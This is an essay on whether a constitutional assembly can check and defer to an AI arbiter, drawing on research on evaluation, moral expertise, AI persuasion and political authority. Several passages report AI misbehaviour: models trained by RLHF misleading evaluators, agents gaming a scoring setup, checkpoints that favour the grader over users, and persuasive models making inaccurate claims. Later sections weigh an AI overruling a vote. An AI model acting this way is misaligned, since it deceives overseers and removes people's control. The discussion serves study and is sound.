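A check becomes weaker once developers use it to train or select the system it is supposed to test. Suppose a right answer passes some check 95% of the time and a wrong one passes 10% of the time. A pass then raises the odds that an answer is right by a factor of 9.5, which turns an even chance into about 90%. Now suppose the developers train the system to pass this same check. Its scores rise, because its right answers now pass 99% of the time and its wrong ones 90%. A pass now raises the odds by a factor of only 1.1, which turns an even chance into about 52%.

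Something like this happened in an earlier study led by Wen, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people approve of. After this training, the models were no better at answering difficult reading questions or writing programs, but people who had a few minutes to judge each answer approved more answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but convincing wrong answers earned approval, so the models produced more of them.

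Wen and colleagues report that the agents that reached 0.97 on the weak-to-strong problem also found ways around the scoring. On a set of mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On programming problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of those models was usually right. The exercise was meant to test learning from a weak supervisor, which neither trick involves. Limiting the number of submissions stopped this only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

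Consistency is becoming a training target too. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) recommends this, partly because it often requires no correct answers. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster to pass one consistency check, it didn't reliably do better on other checks or become more accurate. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models they had deliberately taught to misbehave. The training usually reduced cheating on tasks, but it tended to make models more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Depending on the method, only 12–42% of runs reduced such agreement.

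Africa and Mani also proved that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad in some way the score doesn't measure, picking the top-scoring answer makes bad answers more common, and the problem grows with the number of answers. If higher-scoring answers are less likely to be bad, choosing from more answers makes bad ones less common. A developer who tries a hundred versions of a system and keeps the one that does best on the assembly's questions is selecting in the same way, even without training on those questions.

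Training may also teach a system to care about the scoring itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run that included no safety training. They led each version to believe that the program grading it favored one behavior while its users or developers wanted another, and observed which preference it followed. The later versions followed the grader more often. A system with this tendency could pass every proxy check it expected someone to score, so its answers to the planted questions would be weak evidence about the rest of its work.

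The assembly could protect its checks by writing them itself and keeping them from the developer until the system is final. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an opponent invent new consistency checks that it expects the system to fail, so that the system has no fixed list to learn. Formal proofs are more reliable when a system is trained to pass the checks, because training can't make an invalid step valid. But a system rewarded for theorems that Lean accepts could learn to propose statements that are easy to prove and sound more important than they are, so people would have to read those statements even more carefully.

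### A question that a trusted system cannot answer

Suppose someone asks an AI system, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If it answers yes, it is wrong, because it didn't answer no. If it answers no, it is also wrong, because it did answer no. A system that never makes a false claim therefore has to decline to answer. But anyone who trusts it never to make a false claim can work out that it won't answer no. That person then knows the answer to a question that the system can't answer.

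Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turned this kind of puzzle into a theorem. They define three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

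The theorem states that no system can have all three. In the main example, the system's task is to decide whether computer programs always stop or sometimes run forever. Call the system A, and let G be a program that works as follows:

1. Ask A whether G always stops.
2. If A says that it does, run forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

If A said that G always stops, G would run forever and A would have made a false claim. An accurate A therefore never says so, which means that G always reaches the third line and stops. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that G stops. They have solved a problem that A can't solve, so A lacks human-level reasoning. (This version assumes that A always finishes its own work and gives the same answer each time. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove the theorem without those assumptions.)

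Allowing for uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system whose stated probabilities only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth. If the system always finishes its work, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but the system can't give any answer about it. Building a better system that can handle this program doesn't help, because someone can then write a new program that the better system can't answer about either.

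The theorem is only a limited objection to AI arbiters. It shows that certain problems exist, all of them built around the system's own answers, and the system might still outperform people on everything else. It also doesn't show that people reason better than machines. People solve the problem only by assuming that A is accurate, and if A isn't, their argument fails and G may run forever. A could go through the same argument, but announcing that G stops would make the announcement false.

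Panigrahy and Sharan also use "trust" in an unusually strong sense. People trust a system, in this sense, if they assume that it never makes a false claim, whether or not they have evidence for this. Warranted trust needs evidence, but it can allow for mistakes. No number of planted questions could show that a system is infallible, and the assembly doesn't need an infallible one. If the members had good evidence that the system was right about constitutions 99% of the time, the main theorem would give them no reason to doubt it.

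The assembly could still ask a question of this kind by accident. Suppose a majority of members resent depending on the system and have resolved to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. If someone then asks the system whether the assembly will adopt the twenty-five-year rule, and it has to announce its answer before the vote, that answer will be wrong however wise the system is.

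## Judgments about values, which no later outcome settles

Once the assembly has voted, everyone will know whether the system predicted the vote correctly, just as people who know no astronomy can see whether an astronomer predicted an eclipse correctly. But no later event will show whether keeping laws up to date matters more than the security of minorities. Even people who had watched the twenty-five-year rule at work for two centuries, and agreed about all its effects, could disagree about whether it was worth having.

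### Who can check a moral expert

In 2007 the philosopher Michael Cholbi described what he called the *credentials problem*. Recognizing good advice about a hard moral question takes moral expertise, and people with that expertise don't need the advice. So even if moral experts exist, Cholbi argued, the people who need them can't identify them.

McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, raises a related puzzle for moral realists, who think that moral questions have right answers independent of anyone's opinion. People readily defer to experts about obscure facts in chemistry or history. If there are obscure moral facts too, some people presumably know more of them, and the rest of us should defer to those people. Yet it seems odd to adopt a moral view just because an expert holds it. This may be because we have no independent way to check a moral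 expert's reliability. Someone who can't forecast the weather can check a forecaster by looking out the window, but she has to use her own moral judgment to check someone else's.

Suppose a member of the assembly is right about 85% of yes-or-no moral questions, though she can't tell which ones. She asks the system 100 such questions and counts the agreements. A system that was always right would agree with her about 85 times. A system that was right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes were independent of hers, would agree about 78 times (0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78). A system that had learned to copy her opinions would agree all 100 times. She could detect a system that answered at random, because it would agree only about 50 times, but she would rank the copy above two systems with better judgment than hers.

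*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* gives a different explanation of why moral deference seems odd. The paper traces the oddness to the fact that it is suspicious to defer to an *epistemic peer*, someone no better placed to know the answer than you are. If that is right, deferring to an adviser who clearly had better moral judgment would be fine. But the assembly doesn't know whether its system has better judgment, and it can't find out by checking how often the system agrees with its members.

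### Evidence short of an outcome

The assembly can still rule out some bad arbiters, perhaps by starting with easy moral questions, such as whether a government may torture children to frighten their parents. A system that got these wrong would be unfit for harder ones. But nearly any system trained on human writing could pass, and people have been wrong about questions that seemed easy to them. Aristotle thought some people were slaves by nature, so an adviser with better judgment would have failed a test he set on slavery.

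A harder test would be to train a system only on texts written before 1700 and ask it about slavery. If it condemned slavery more firmly than most of those texts did, that would be some evidence that its methods can improve on the opinions it learned from. However, the test would still treat today's opinions as the correct answers.

Consistency checks can catch some moral mistakes, but they miss a system that is always unfair in the same way. Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger, points out in *Can AI do philosophy?* that reasoning may only make a person's beliefs more coherent, so someone who starts with the wrong intuitions could stay wrong.

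The members could also check for known biases. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* surveys evidence that people's moral judgments are not perfectly reliable. For example, people can reach opposite verdicts on the same case when it is described in two ways that differ only in morally irrelevant details. Bentham's Bulldog writes that people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and expects superintelligent systems to be free of such biases.

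This would remove one source of error, but people disagree about what counts as a bias. Whoever writes the list of biases has to decide, for example, whether someone who cares more about her own country's citizens than about foreigners is biased or doing her duty.

Many moral disagreements also depend partly on facts. If the system has a good forecasting record, the members have some reason to accept its estimate of how many protections would lapse under the twenty-five-year rule, and that estimate may settle the question for some of them. But the record is not evidence about how much each lapsed protection should count.

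Cholbi also argued that someone who is indifferent to her own moral advice is not really a moral expert. This suggests that non-experts can test an adviser by checking whether it follows its own advice. Mythos 5 would have failed this test, because it attacked a target that it usually called out of bounds when asked. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, since sincere people can have bad moral views.

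Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, adds that moral experts need to know moral theory, partly so that they can counsel non-experts. The assembly's system may have an excellent theory, but it can't use that theory to counsel members who can't follow it.

### Acting on advice without understanding it

Some philosophers think it would be a mistake for the members to simply adopt the system's moral conclusions, even if they somehow knew that its moral judgment was better than theirs.

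Suppose someone stops eating meat only because a reliable friend tells her it is wrong. She may now know that it is wrong, but she can't explain why or work out whether the same reasons apply to eggs. She lacks what Alison Hills (2009) called *moral understanding*. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) discusses several objections to relying on moral testimony, including that people should gain moral understanding and use it to make their own judgments, and that relying on testimony may damage their character.

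*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* relates this to Kant's view that people should do their duty because it is their duty. Someone who acts only because another person told her to may do the right thing but not for the right reason. Hills and McGrath both argued in 2009 that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action.

*Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) accepts that understanding is valuable and that testimony alone can't provide it. But it doesn't follow that people should ignore reliable testimony. A person who doesn't understand why something is wrong won't gain that understanding by ignoring a friend who knows it is wrong.

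The case for deferring is stronger when other people will suffer from a mistake. Suppose a member would vote to wrong a minority 20% of the time if she followed her own judgment, but only 5% of the time if she deferred to the system. If she refuses to defer because she wants to act on her own understanding, the minority bears the extra risk.

In *A plea for moral deference*, Sreenivasan recounts that philosophers have called moral deference "unacceptable," "off-putting" and "fishy." David Enoch, who called it "fishy," nevertheless defended the practice in 2014. His defense seems right for the assembly's vote, provided the members have good evidence that deferring would reduce the risk.

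Understanding why the system recommended a rule would still be useful after the vote. Sixty years later, a court might have to decide whether a rule that statutes lapse after twenty-five years also covers treaties. Judges often settle such questions by asking what the rule is for. If nobody ever understood why the system recommended it, they would have to guess or ask the system again.

### How people rate AI moral advice

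People tend to rate AI systems' moral advice highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral evaluations without revealing who had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations above those written by undergraduates.

In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) report in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* that participants rated the model's advice above Appiah's on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness. They warn that GPT-4o's training data may have covered the period when some of the columns appeared.

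Meincke and colleagues ran their own comparison in 2023, using GPT-4 and twenty of Appiah's columns published after the model's release. Their raters included members of the public, MBA students, clergy and academics. Raters who saw one answer at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Those who chose between two unlabeled answers preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The clergy and academics chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them took part in this comparison, too few to distinguish the result from an even split.

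Before seeing any advice, 72.6% of participants in a second experiment said they would rather have it from a human expert than from an AI system. Among those who read both answers with labels, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% without labels.

These results show that people like the advice, but they are weak evidence that it is wise, because most raters face the credentials problem too. A rater who calls an answer correct may only mean that she agrees with it.

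Style can also affect ratings. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's high ratings to how its answers were written. Style is less of a problem in the study by Meincke and colleagues, who gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example so that its answers would sound like his.

An earlier paper, *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that ChatGPT gave conflicting advice on the same moral issue and that its advice still affected what people thought. At least one of two opposite answers to the same question must be wrong, so people can't have been responding only to whether the advice was right.

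*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a donation with an AI adviser or another person, or didn't discuss it at all. Participants judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. Donations didn't differ between the three groups, so people may rate an adviser highly without acting on its advice.

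Even if GPT-4's advice is as good as Appiah's, that is on the everyday problems people send to newspapers, where readers can often follow the reasons and compare them with their own experience. The assembly is asking about something far less familiar and can't follow the reasons. If the system's judgment were much better than the assembly members' own, they might rate its best advice poorly, for the same reason that the copy did best in the agreement test.

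### Whether people endorse a judgment after reflection

Considered opinions might be a better test of moral advice than first impressions, which are a poor one. Philosophers use the term *reflective equilibrium* for the state a person reaches by revising her judgments about particular cases and her general principles until they fit together. People could assess the system's past recommendations this way, after learning the relevant facts and hearing the objections. If they often came to accept advice they had at first rejected, the system would have something like a track record on moral questions.

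Some philosophers think that what is morally right is simply whatever people would value under ideal conditions. On that view, people's endorsement of a moral judgment under those conditions would settle whether it is right. On other views, endorsement is only evidence, because a whole society could reflect carefully and still be wrong.

Either way, the test fails if the system itself produces the endorsement. AI systems can already change people's political opinions in a few minutes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. In each political conversation, the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final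 ratings with those of people who had no political conversation with a model.

One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by about 12 points. The researchers assigned the models a balanced mix of left-wing and right-wing positions, so the models weren't simply leading people toward one side's views. People who came to agree with a model did so partly because of its assigned position.

The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. This made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as they could. But it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the factual claims from the version of GPT-4o that moved opinion most were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another.

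Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a program to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had it choose the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. Among the open-weight models they tested, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the combination of conditions they estimated would be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. A developer who trained an arbiter to win people's endorsement would similarly be selecting for persuasiveness.

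When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better, so the false claims may not have been what persuaded them. The number of claims seemed to matter more than whether they were true. An arbiter might therefore be able to persuade people using only true statements, by choosing which ones to mention. Its honesty would make the process less objectionable, but people's endorsement would still be poor evidence that it was right.

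Experts in persuasion did no better against the models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people, including finalists and semifinalists from major international debating competitions. Among participants who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. The AI systems wrote much more and much faster than the people. When the researchers limited one system to human speed and message length, it did no better than the debaters.

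Participants could barely tell when a speaker was making false claims. Their sense that a speaker had lied had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that speaker's claims that were false. They also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones.

### Keeping the arbiter's influence out of the test

The assembly could reduce this problem by waiting to vote until some time after the system's last argument, which would let much of the system's influence wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI systems' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But these participants had mostly had short conversations, while the assembly's members might consult the system every day. Some participants may also have returned to their old opinions without deciding, on reflection, that the system's arguments were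 weak.

The assembly could also measure how much of the endorsement came from persuasion. It could have the system argue for the twenty-five-year rule to one group of citizens and against it to a similar group. If most people in each group came to agree with what they heard, their endorsement would be useless as evidence. This test works only if the system argues equally hard for both sides.

Another option is to keep the system out of the discussion and have citizens examine its recommendation with the help of books, human experts and one another. They would then lack the considerations that led the system to its conclusion, and might reject a good rule because nobody could explain it to them.

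Waiting would not solve the problem either. Even if people still approved of the rule a century after the country adopted it, the rule would have helped form the opinions they used to judge it. They would have grown up under it, with schools and political parties that had adapted to it, and they might have come to approve of thirty-year or fifty-year terms just as easily.

Even an arbiter that wanted to avoid manipulating people would find it difficult. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), imagines a system that can foresee how its presentation of a question will change people's answers. It can't avoid the choice by asking them which presentation is fair, because it can also foresee how its wording of that question will affect their answer. Some of its choices may also be too complicated to explain. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal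 capacity, thinks philosophers don't yet understand well enough where legitimate influence ends and manipulation begins.

### Whether anyone can check philosophy

The assembly's question about values is partly philosophical, and researchers disagree about whether people could verify an AI system's philosophical work. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about this for years, worried that AI systems might be much worse at philosophy than at science and technology. Dai compared this to image generators at the time, which often drew hands with four or six fingers even though they were good at most other things. Developers could easily see that the hands needed fixing because anyone can count fingers, but bad philosophy can be much harder to spot.

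In Forethought's June 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discussed whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future. Metaphilosophy asks what philosophy is and how it makes progress. If people knew that, they could check whether a system was using a reliable method, even if they couldn't check its conclusions.

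Carlsmith contrasts philosophy with long-range forecasting, where people can at least grade short-range or old forecasts. Ethical judgments never get this kind of feedback. People can see which moral views become popular, but popularity doesn't show whether those views are right.

Carlsmith expects advanced systems to become capable of good philosophy, meaning philosophy that people would endorse after reflection, but is more worried about whether they will do it. There may be no single correct way to extend human moral ideas to new cases, but people could still care a great deal about having it done their way. Even a system that knew exactly how they would want to extend the idea of honesty might extend it differently.

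Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic and sees about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. Part of the argument is that people already know some things nobody can verify, such as that stars continue to exist after they leave the visible universe. Evolution didn't select people for philosophical ability, yet they acquired some as a by-product of general intelligence. AI systems might acquire it the same way, and developers could also train them for it.

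One proposal relies on good philosophy usually being easier to recognize than to produce. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. This might produce systems somewhat better at philosophy than the human graders. Those systems would grade the next generation, and so on. But at some point a system might no longer be able to recognize work better than its own. There may also be several equally good ways of doing philosophy. If the best possible Kantian reasons as well as the best possible utilitarian, grading their reasoning won't show which of them is right. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, a research organization, doubts that this repeated grading works as well as it would need to.

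Another proposal, from Carl Shulman, who has long studied the future of AI, is to train many systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. Developers would test which systems did best on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then put the philosophical questions to those systems.

Bentham's Bulldog considers this perhaps the most promising plan, but acknowledges that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about ethics. For example, a strong preference for simple theories might help a system discover laws of physics but cause it to ignore an important moral consideration. Two systems might also reason equally well about everything else and reach different moral conclusions because they started with different moral intuitions.

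Agreement among several systems that use very different methods would be better evidence than the usual agreement among AI models. But if all the systems learned their moral intuitions from the same human writing, they could still make the same mistake.

Carlsmith thinks people can leave many philosophical questions open for now. People get such questions wrong all the time, and most of these mistakes aren't catastrophic, because people can recover from them. Carlsmith suggests first building AI systems that reliably follow instructions, then using them to find better ways to evaluate philosophy, and only then turning to some of the most delicate questions. The assembly could take the same approach by leaving the constitution open to amendment in the meantime. But Carlsmith worries that the problem of manipulation can't be put off, because the systems people use for this research will already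 be able to manipulate them.

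## Whether better judgment gives a right to decide

Suppose all these checks somehow succeed. The system is wise about constitutions, and every citizen, including those who dislike its advice, has good evidence that it is. The assembly's members can then reasonably believe that the twenty-five-year rule is the best one available, even though they can't follow the reasons for it.

This gives them a strong reason to vote for the rule. But if the system had a right to decide, the rule would bind the country even if they voted against it. Courts would have to enforce it, and a citizen who thought the assembly should have the last word would be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether wisdom could give anyone a right like that.

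Assuming the system is wise removes some familiar objections. Dahl doubted that any group of guardians could have enough knowledge and virtue to govern, but here everyone knows that the system has both. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a large and varied group of people deliberating together will decide better than any expert. Rost points out that her argument assumes all the participants have the same kind of mind, so it may not apply to an AI system, and here the system decides better than the group anyway. Anyone who still objects to the system having the last word needs a reason unrelated to how well it decides.

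### The people who pay for a worse decision

This example, with invented figures, shows why someone might think the system has a right to decide. Suppose everyone knows that over the next century, courts will wrongly imprison about 100 people under the system's twenty-five-year rule and 400 under the rule the assembly would choose on its own, mostly by applying old laws that nobody got around to repealing. If the members reject the system's rule because they want to make the choice themselves, courts will wrongly imprison about 300 more people.

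The philosopher Richard Arneson would side with those 300. In "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004), he argued that nobody has a basic right to a share of political power, because it is power over other people and only its results can justify it. While a patient who refuses an operation risks her own life, a member who votes against a better constitution mostly risks other people's freedom.

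Jason Brennan argues that incompetent voters may have no right to rule, and he makes a similar point about juries. A defendant can object to a guilty verdict if the jurors didn't pay attention to the evidence, even if the court selected them properly. Rost describes rule by a superintelligent system as the logical extreme of Brennan's argument.

On Arneson's view, a system's right to decide depends on everything that would happen if it made the final decisions, including how people would react, so wisdom alone doesn't give it that right. If citizens rioted against a rule the system had imposed, and the riots did more harm than the rule prevented, the system would have no right to impose it. The system would also have to do better than the alternatives, such as advising an assembly that then votes. Since everyone has good evidence that the advice is right, the members would usually take it,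 and the country would get most of the benefit without giving up the vote.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known account of how better judgment could give someone authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *service conception*, which he had set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have. Rost notes that this doesn't require them to understand the authority's reasoning.

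The main part of the account is the *normal justification thesis*, which holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second person would better act on the reasons that apply to her by treating the first person's directives as binding than by relying on her own judgment. The assembly's members already have reasons to keep the laws up to date and to protect minorities. If a member gets 70% of constitutional questions right on her own and would get 90% right by following the system, the thesis supports the system's authority over her on those questions. The system's own goals don't count, so it can't gain authority by being good at increasing demand for AI.

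Authority of this kind can vary from person to person. Raz thought an expert pharmacologist might not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, because she could judge it better herself. Nobody could claim that exemption from an arbiter wiser than every person. But Raz also recognized that authorities often serve people by coordinating them, as traffic laws do. An authority can coordinate people only if they follow it. If half the country obeyed the arbiter and half the assembly, the arbiter might make things worse even though its rule was better.

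Raz's second claim, *pre-emption*, explains what it means to treat a directive as binding. Suppose two neighbors ask an arbitrator to settle where their fence should go, and the arbitrator decides after considering the old maps and the position of the trees. If one neighbor goes on arguing from the maps, he has missed the point of having an arbitrator. The decision replaces the reasons it was based on, so he shouldn't weigh it alongside them.

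A calculation shows why this can make sense. Suppose the member and the system answer yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. Only the system is right on 27% of the questions (0.9 × 0.3), and only she is right on 7% (0.7 × 0.1), so when they disagree, the system is right about 79% of the time. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she gets 70% right, as she would without it. She can improve on the system's 90% only if she can pick out the disagreements in which she is more likely to be right.

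People can sometimes tell that a directive is mistaken without redoing the reasoning behind it. Raz gives the example of adding up thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction, a whole-number answer is clearly wrong, even if it is off by very little, while an answer that is off by thousands may look fine until somebody redoes the sum. Raz left open whether a clearly mistaken directive still binds people. If it doesn't, the members could reject a recommendation that contradicted itself, but not one that merely seemed unwise.

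His third claim, the *independence condition*, limits authority to matters on which acting for the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. A patient should usually accept a pharmacist's instructions about a dose. But even if a matchmaker were better than she was at choosing a husband, it might be more important that she choose him herself. (Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority meets its conditions, and the philosopher Seth Lazar argues for a related requirement of publicity, but the assumption that everyone has good evidence sets both aside.)

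It isn't clear whether choosing a constitution is more like choosing a dose or choosing a husband. Many people value living under laws that they and their fellow citizens made. Rost describes a similar idea in theories of federalism, that local self-government has value even when a higher level of government would be more efficient. But choosing a constitution differs from choosing a husband because the majority also chooses for everyone who disagrees. Under the service conception, the system has no authority over the constitution, however wise it is, if self-government matters enough. It may have that authority if self-government matters less than keeping 300 innocent people out of prison.

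Some critics think the account justifies too much. Tucker (2012), in *The Limits of Razian Authority*, discusses Scott Hershovitz's objection that the normal justification thesis does not rule out the legitimacy of a rational, expert dictator. Tucker finds the objection strong but thinks it works better against the separate limits Raz puts on an authority's jurisdiction. Those limits restrict what an authority may decide, while Hershovitz wants limits on how it decides. A system that seized power and then made excellent rules about suitable matters could satisfy the normal justification thesis and still seem to have no right to rule.

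### Estlund's question

Estlund's objection is stronger because he concedes so much. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers, and that some people know the answers better than others. He denies only that this gives them a right to rule. His reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" (Estlund uses "authority" for the power to give people a duty to obey, and "legitimacy" for the permissibility of enforcing commands. To settle the constitution, the system would need both.)

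In his view, a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to all *qualified* points of view. Crazy or vicious points of view don't count, for example, but a point of view can be qualified and still be mistaken.

Suppose some citizens believe that nobody can be wise about how to live without having been a child, been ill, and lost someone they loved. They admit that the system has passed every test, but they say the tests show only that it is clever. We are assuming that the system is wise and that these citizens have good evidence of it, so they are wrong. But if their point of view is qualified, the system's wisdom still can't justify its ruling them.

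Other candidates for rule by the wise face the same difficulty. People would have to accept that a particular person or group knows best before putting them in charge, and there will usually be a reasonable objection. Estlund considers giving educated voters more power, for instance, and replies that they might have unidentified biases that do more harm than their education does good. Giving everyone one vote avoids this problem because nobody has to accept that somebody else is wiser. Estlund still thinks democracy has authority partly because people with qualified points of view can accept that it tends to decide better than chance, but it doesn't have to decide better than the arbiter would.

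A defender of the arbiter could reply that disagreement about who is wise may not last. Nobody reasonable still denies that astronomers can predict eclipses. If the evidence about the arbiter became that clear, everyone with a qualified point of view would accept that it was wise. But some of them might still deny that its wisdom gave it a right to rule, just as a patient can accept that her surgeon is right and refuse the operation. Estlund's test requires that both claims be acceptable to all of them.

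The 300 prisoners are harder for Estlund to answer. Citizens who distrust the system can object to being governed by it, but the prisoners can object to being governed by the assembly. It isn't obvious why only the citizens' objection should count against the authority of those who govern them. Estlund could say that his test is about who may rule, and that the assembly remains free to adopt the better rule and should. That is true, but it doesn't help the prisoners if the assembly refuses.

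### Equals and masters

Daniel Viehoff, as Rost notes, also rejects rule by experts without doubting that they know more. In a 2014 article, he based democracy's authority on the value of treating one another as equals, which he explained partly by comparison with friendship. Suppose two friends often travel together, and one is better at choosing hotels. If she always got her way because she could afford to go without him, they might have better vacations, but they would no longer be deciding as equals. They could avoid this by taking turns. Similarly, citizens who accept the result of a fair vote avoid letting some of them impose their will on the rest.

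This argument works better against human experts than against the assembly's system. If every citizen has to obey the same machine, none of them ranks above another. Two friends who toss a coin to choose a hotel don't become subject to the coin, but a coin has no owner who can change how it lands. If a company can retrain the system, the people who run the company rank above everyone else. Even if nobody can retrain it, the system may still rule citizens who are equal to one another.

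Philip Pettit's objection rests on freedom rather than on how citizens compare with one another. He defines freedom as *non-domination*, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your life arbitrarily. A slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still unfree, because the master could withdraw that permission. Rost applies this to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. Pettit thinks the state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have "equally shared control" over it. Evidence that an AI ruler is kind shows how it will use its power, but doesn't give citizens any control over it.

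A defender of the system could answer that the 300 prisoners would lose their freedom in a much more obvious sense. It is hard to see why a kind master is worse than a prison cell. Pettit's best reply is that people need some protection in case a kind master changes. Even if everyone has good evidence that the system is wise today, it could still get a bad update in thirty years.

Pettit's objection applies to more than official power. A system able to impose its will on a country would dominate the citizens even if its only legal role was to give advice. Denying it a right to decide wouldn't remove that power, so anyone who accepts Pettit's view also has to ask whether people should build such a system at all. Rost concludes that better institutions can't solve this problem and that solving it requires new political theory.

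The assembly could reduce the domination by asking its question once and then shutting the system down. No master would remain, though later generations would still live under a rule they couldn't change. They would have the same complaint if the assembly had written the rule itself.

Evan Fox-Decent suggests a role between adviser and ruler. He compares the state to a trustee, who looks after other people's interests but may not have been chosen by them. Rost thinks this theory leaves the most room for a limited role for AI in government. But the theory requires that people be able to end the arrangement, so it could more easily justify letting the system manage a power grid under supervision than letting it write a rule that nobody can repeal.

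### When refusing costs lives

Emergencies are the hardest cases for people who deny that better judgment can give someone authority. Estlund himself discusses one in which a flight attendant, after a plane crash, tells a passenger named Joe to help her with the injured, and he refuses to accept that she is in charge. Estlund thinks Joe still has a duty to do as she says, because it would be wrong for him to refuse her authority, and so his refusal doesn't release him. Estlund calls this *normative consent*.

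An AI arbiter might sometimes be in the flight attendant's position. Suppose a dam is about to fail, and the system can work out within seconds which roads to close and which towns to evacuate first. A local official who insisted on forming his own opinion would get people killed. It seems right that he should obey, apparently because the system's judgment is better and there is no time to argue.

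But the flight attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, and nobody thinks it lets her choose where Joe lives afterward. The assembly faces no such emergency. It has months to consider the rule and can adopt it by vote.

Arneson's side could reply that a bad constitution harms people as surely as a plane crash does, only more slowly, so if Joe may not refuse, it's unclear why the assembly may. Perhaps the assembly may not refuse either, and its members might act very wrongly if they rejected the rule merely out of pride. But legislatures sometimes act wrongly in decisions they have every right to make, and the fact that they ought to have passed a law doesn't bring it into force.

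If rejecting the system's decision would kill a million people, and the assembly knew this and rejected it anyway, it might be right to override the vote. Opponents of rule by the wise can accept this without giving the system a general right to decide, just as breaking down a neighbor's door to put out a fire doesn't give someone the right to enter whenever they like. This reply is less convincing if such emergencies are frequent, because a system that had good grounds to override the assembly every week would in effect be governing.

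For the assembly's own question, the arguments against a right to decide seem stronger. If everyone has good evidence that the system is wise, it can usually persuade a majority to follow its advice. A right to overrule the majority would matter only when people rejected the advice despite that evidence. The harms from keeping the old rules would build up slowly, so there would usually be time to try again to persuade them. Overruling the vote with a permanent rule would also take away later majorities' power to decide.

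### Four cases at the floodgates

Warranted trust and legitimacy can each exist without the other. Imagine a town on a river, where one person decides when to open the floodgates:

| Who controls the gates | Do people have good reason to trust the decisions? | Does this person have a right to make them? |
|---|---|---|
| A hydrologist with a long record of preventing floods, whom the town appointed | Yes | Yes |
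| A stranger who knows nothing about rivers and stole the keys | No | No |
| The same hydrologist, after the town dismissed her and she changed the locks | Yes | No |
| The mayor's nephew, whom the town properly appointed and who is usually wrong about the river | No | Yes |

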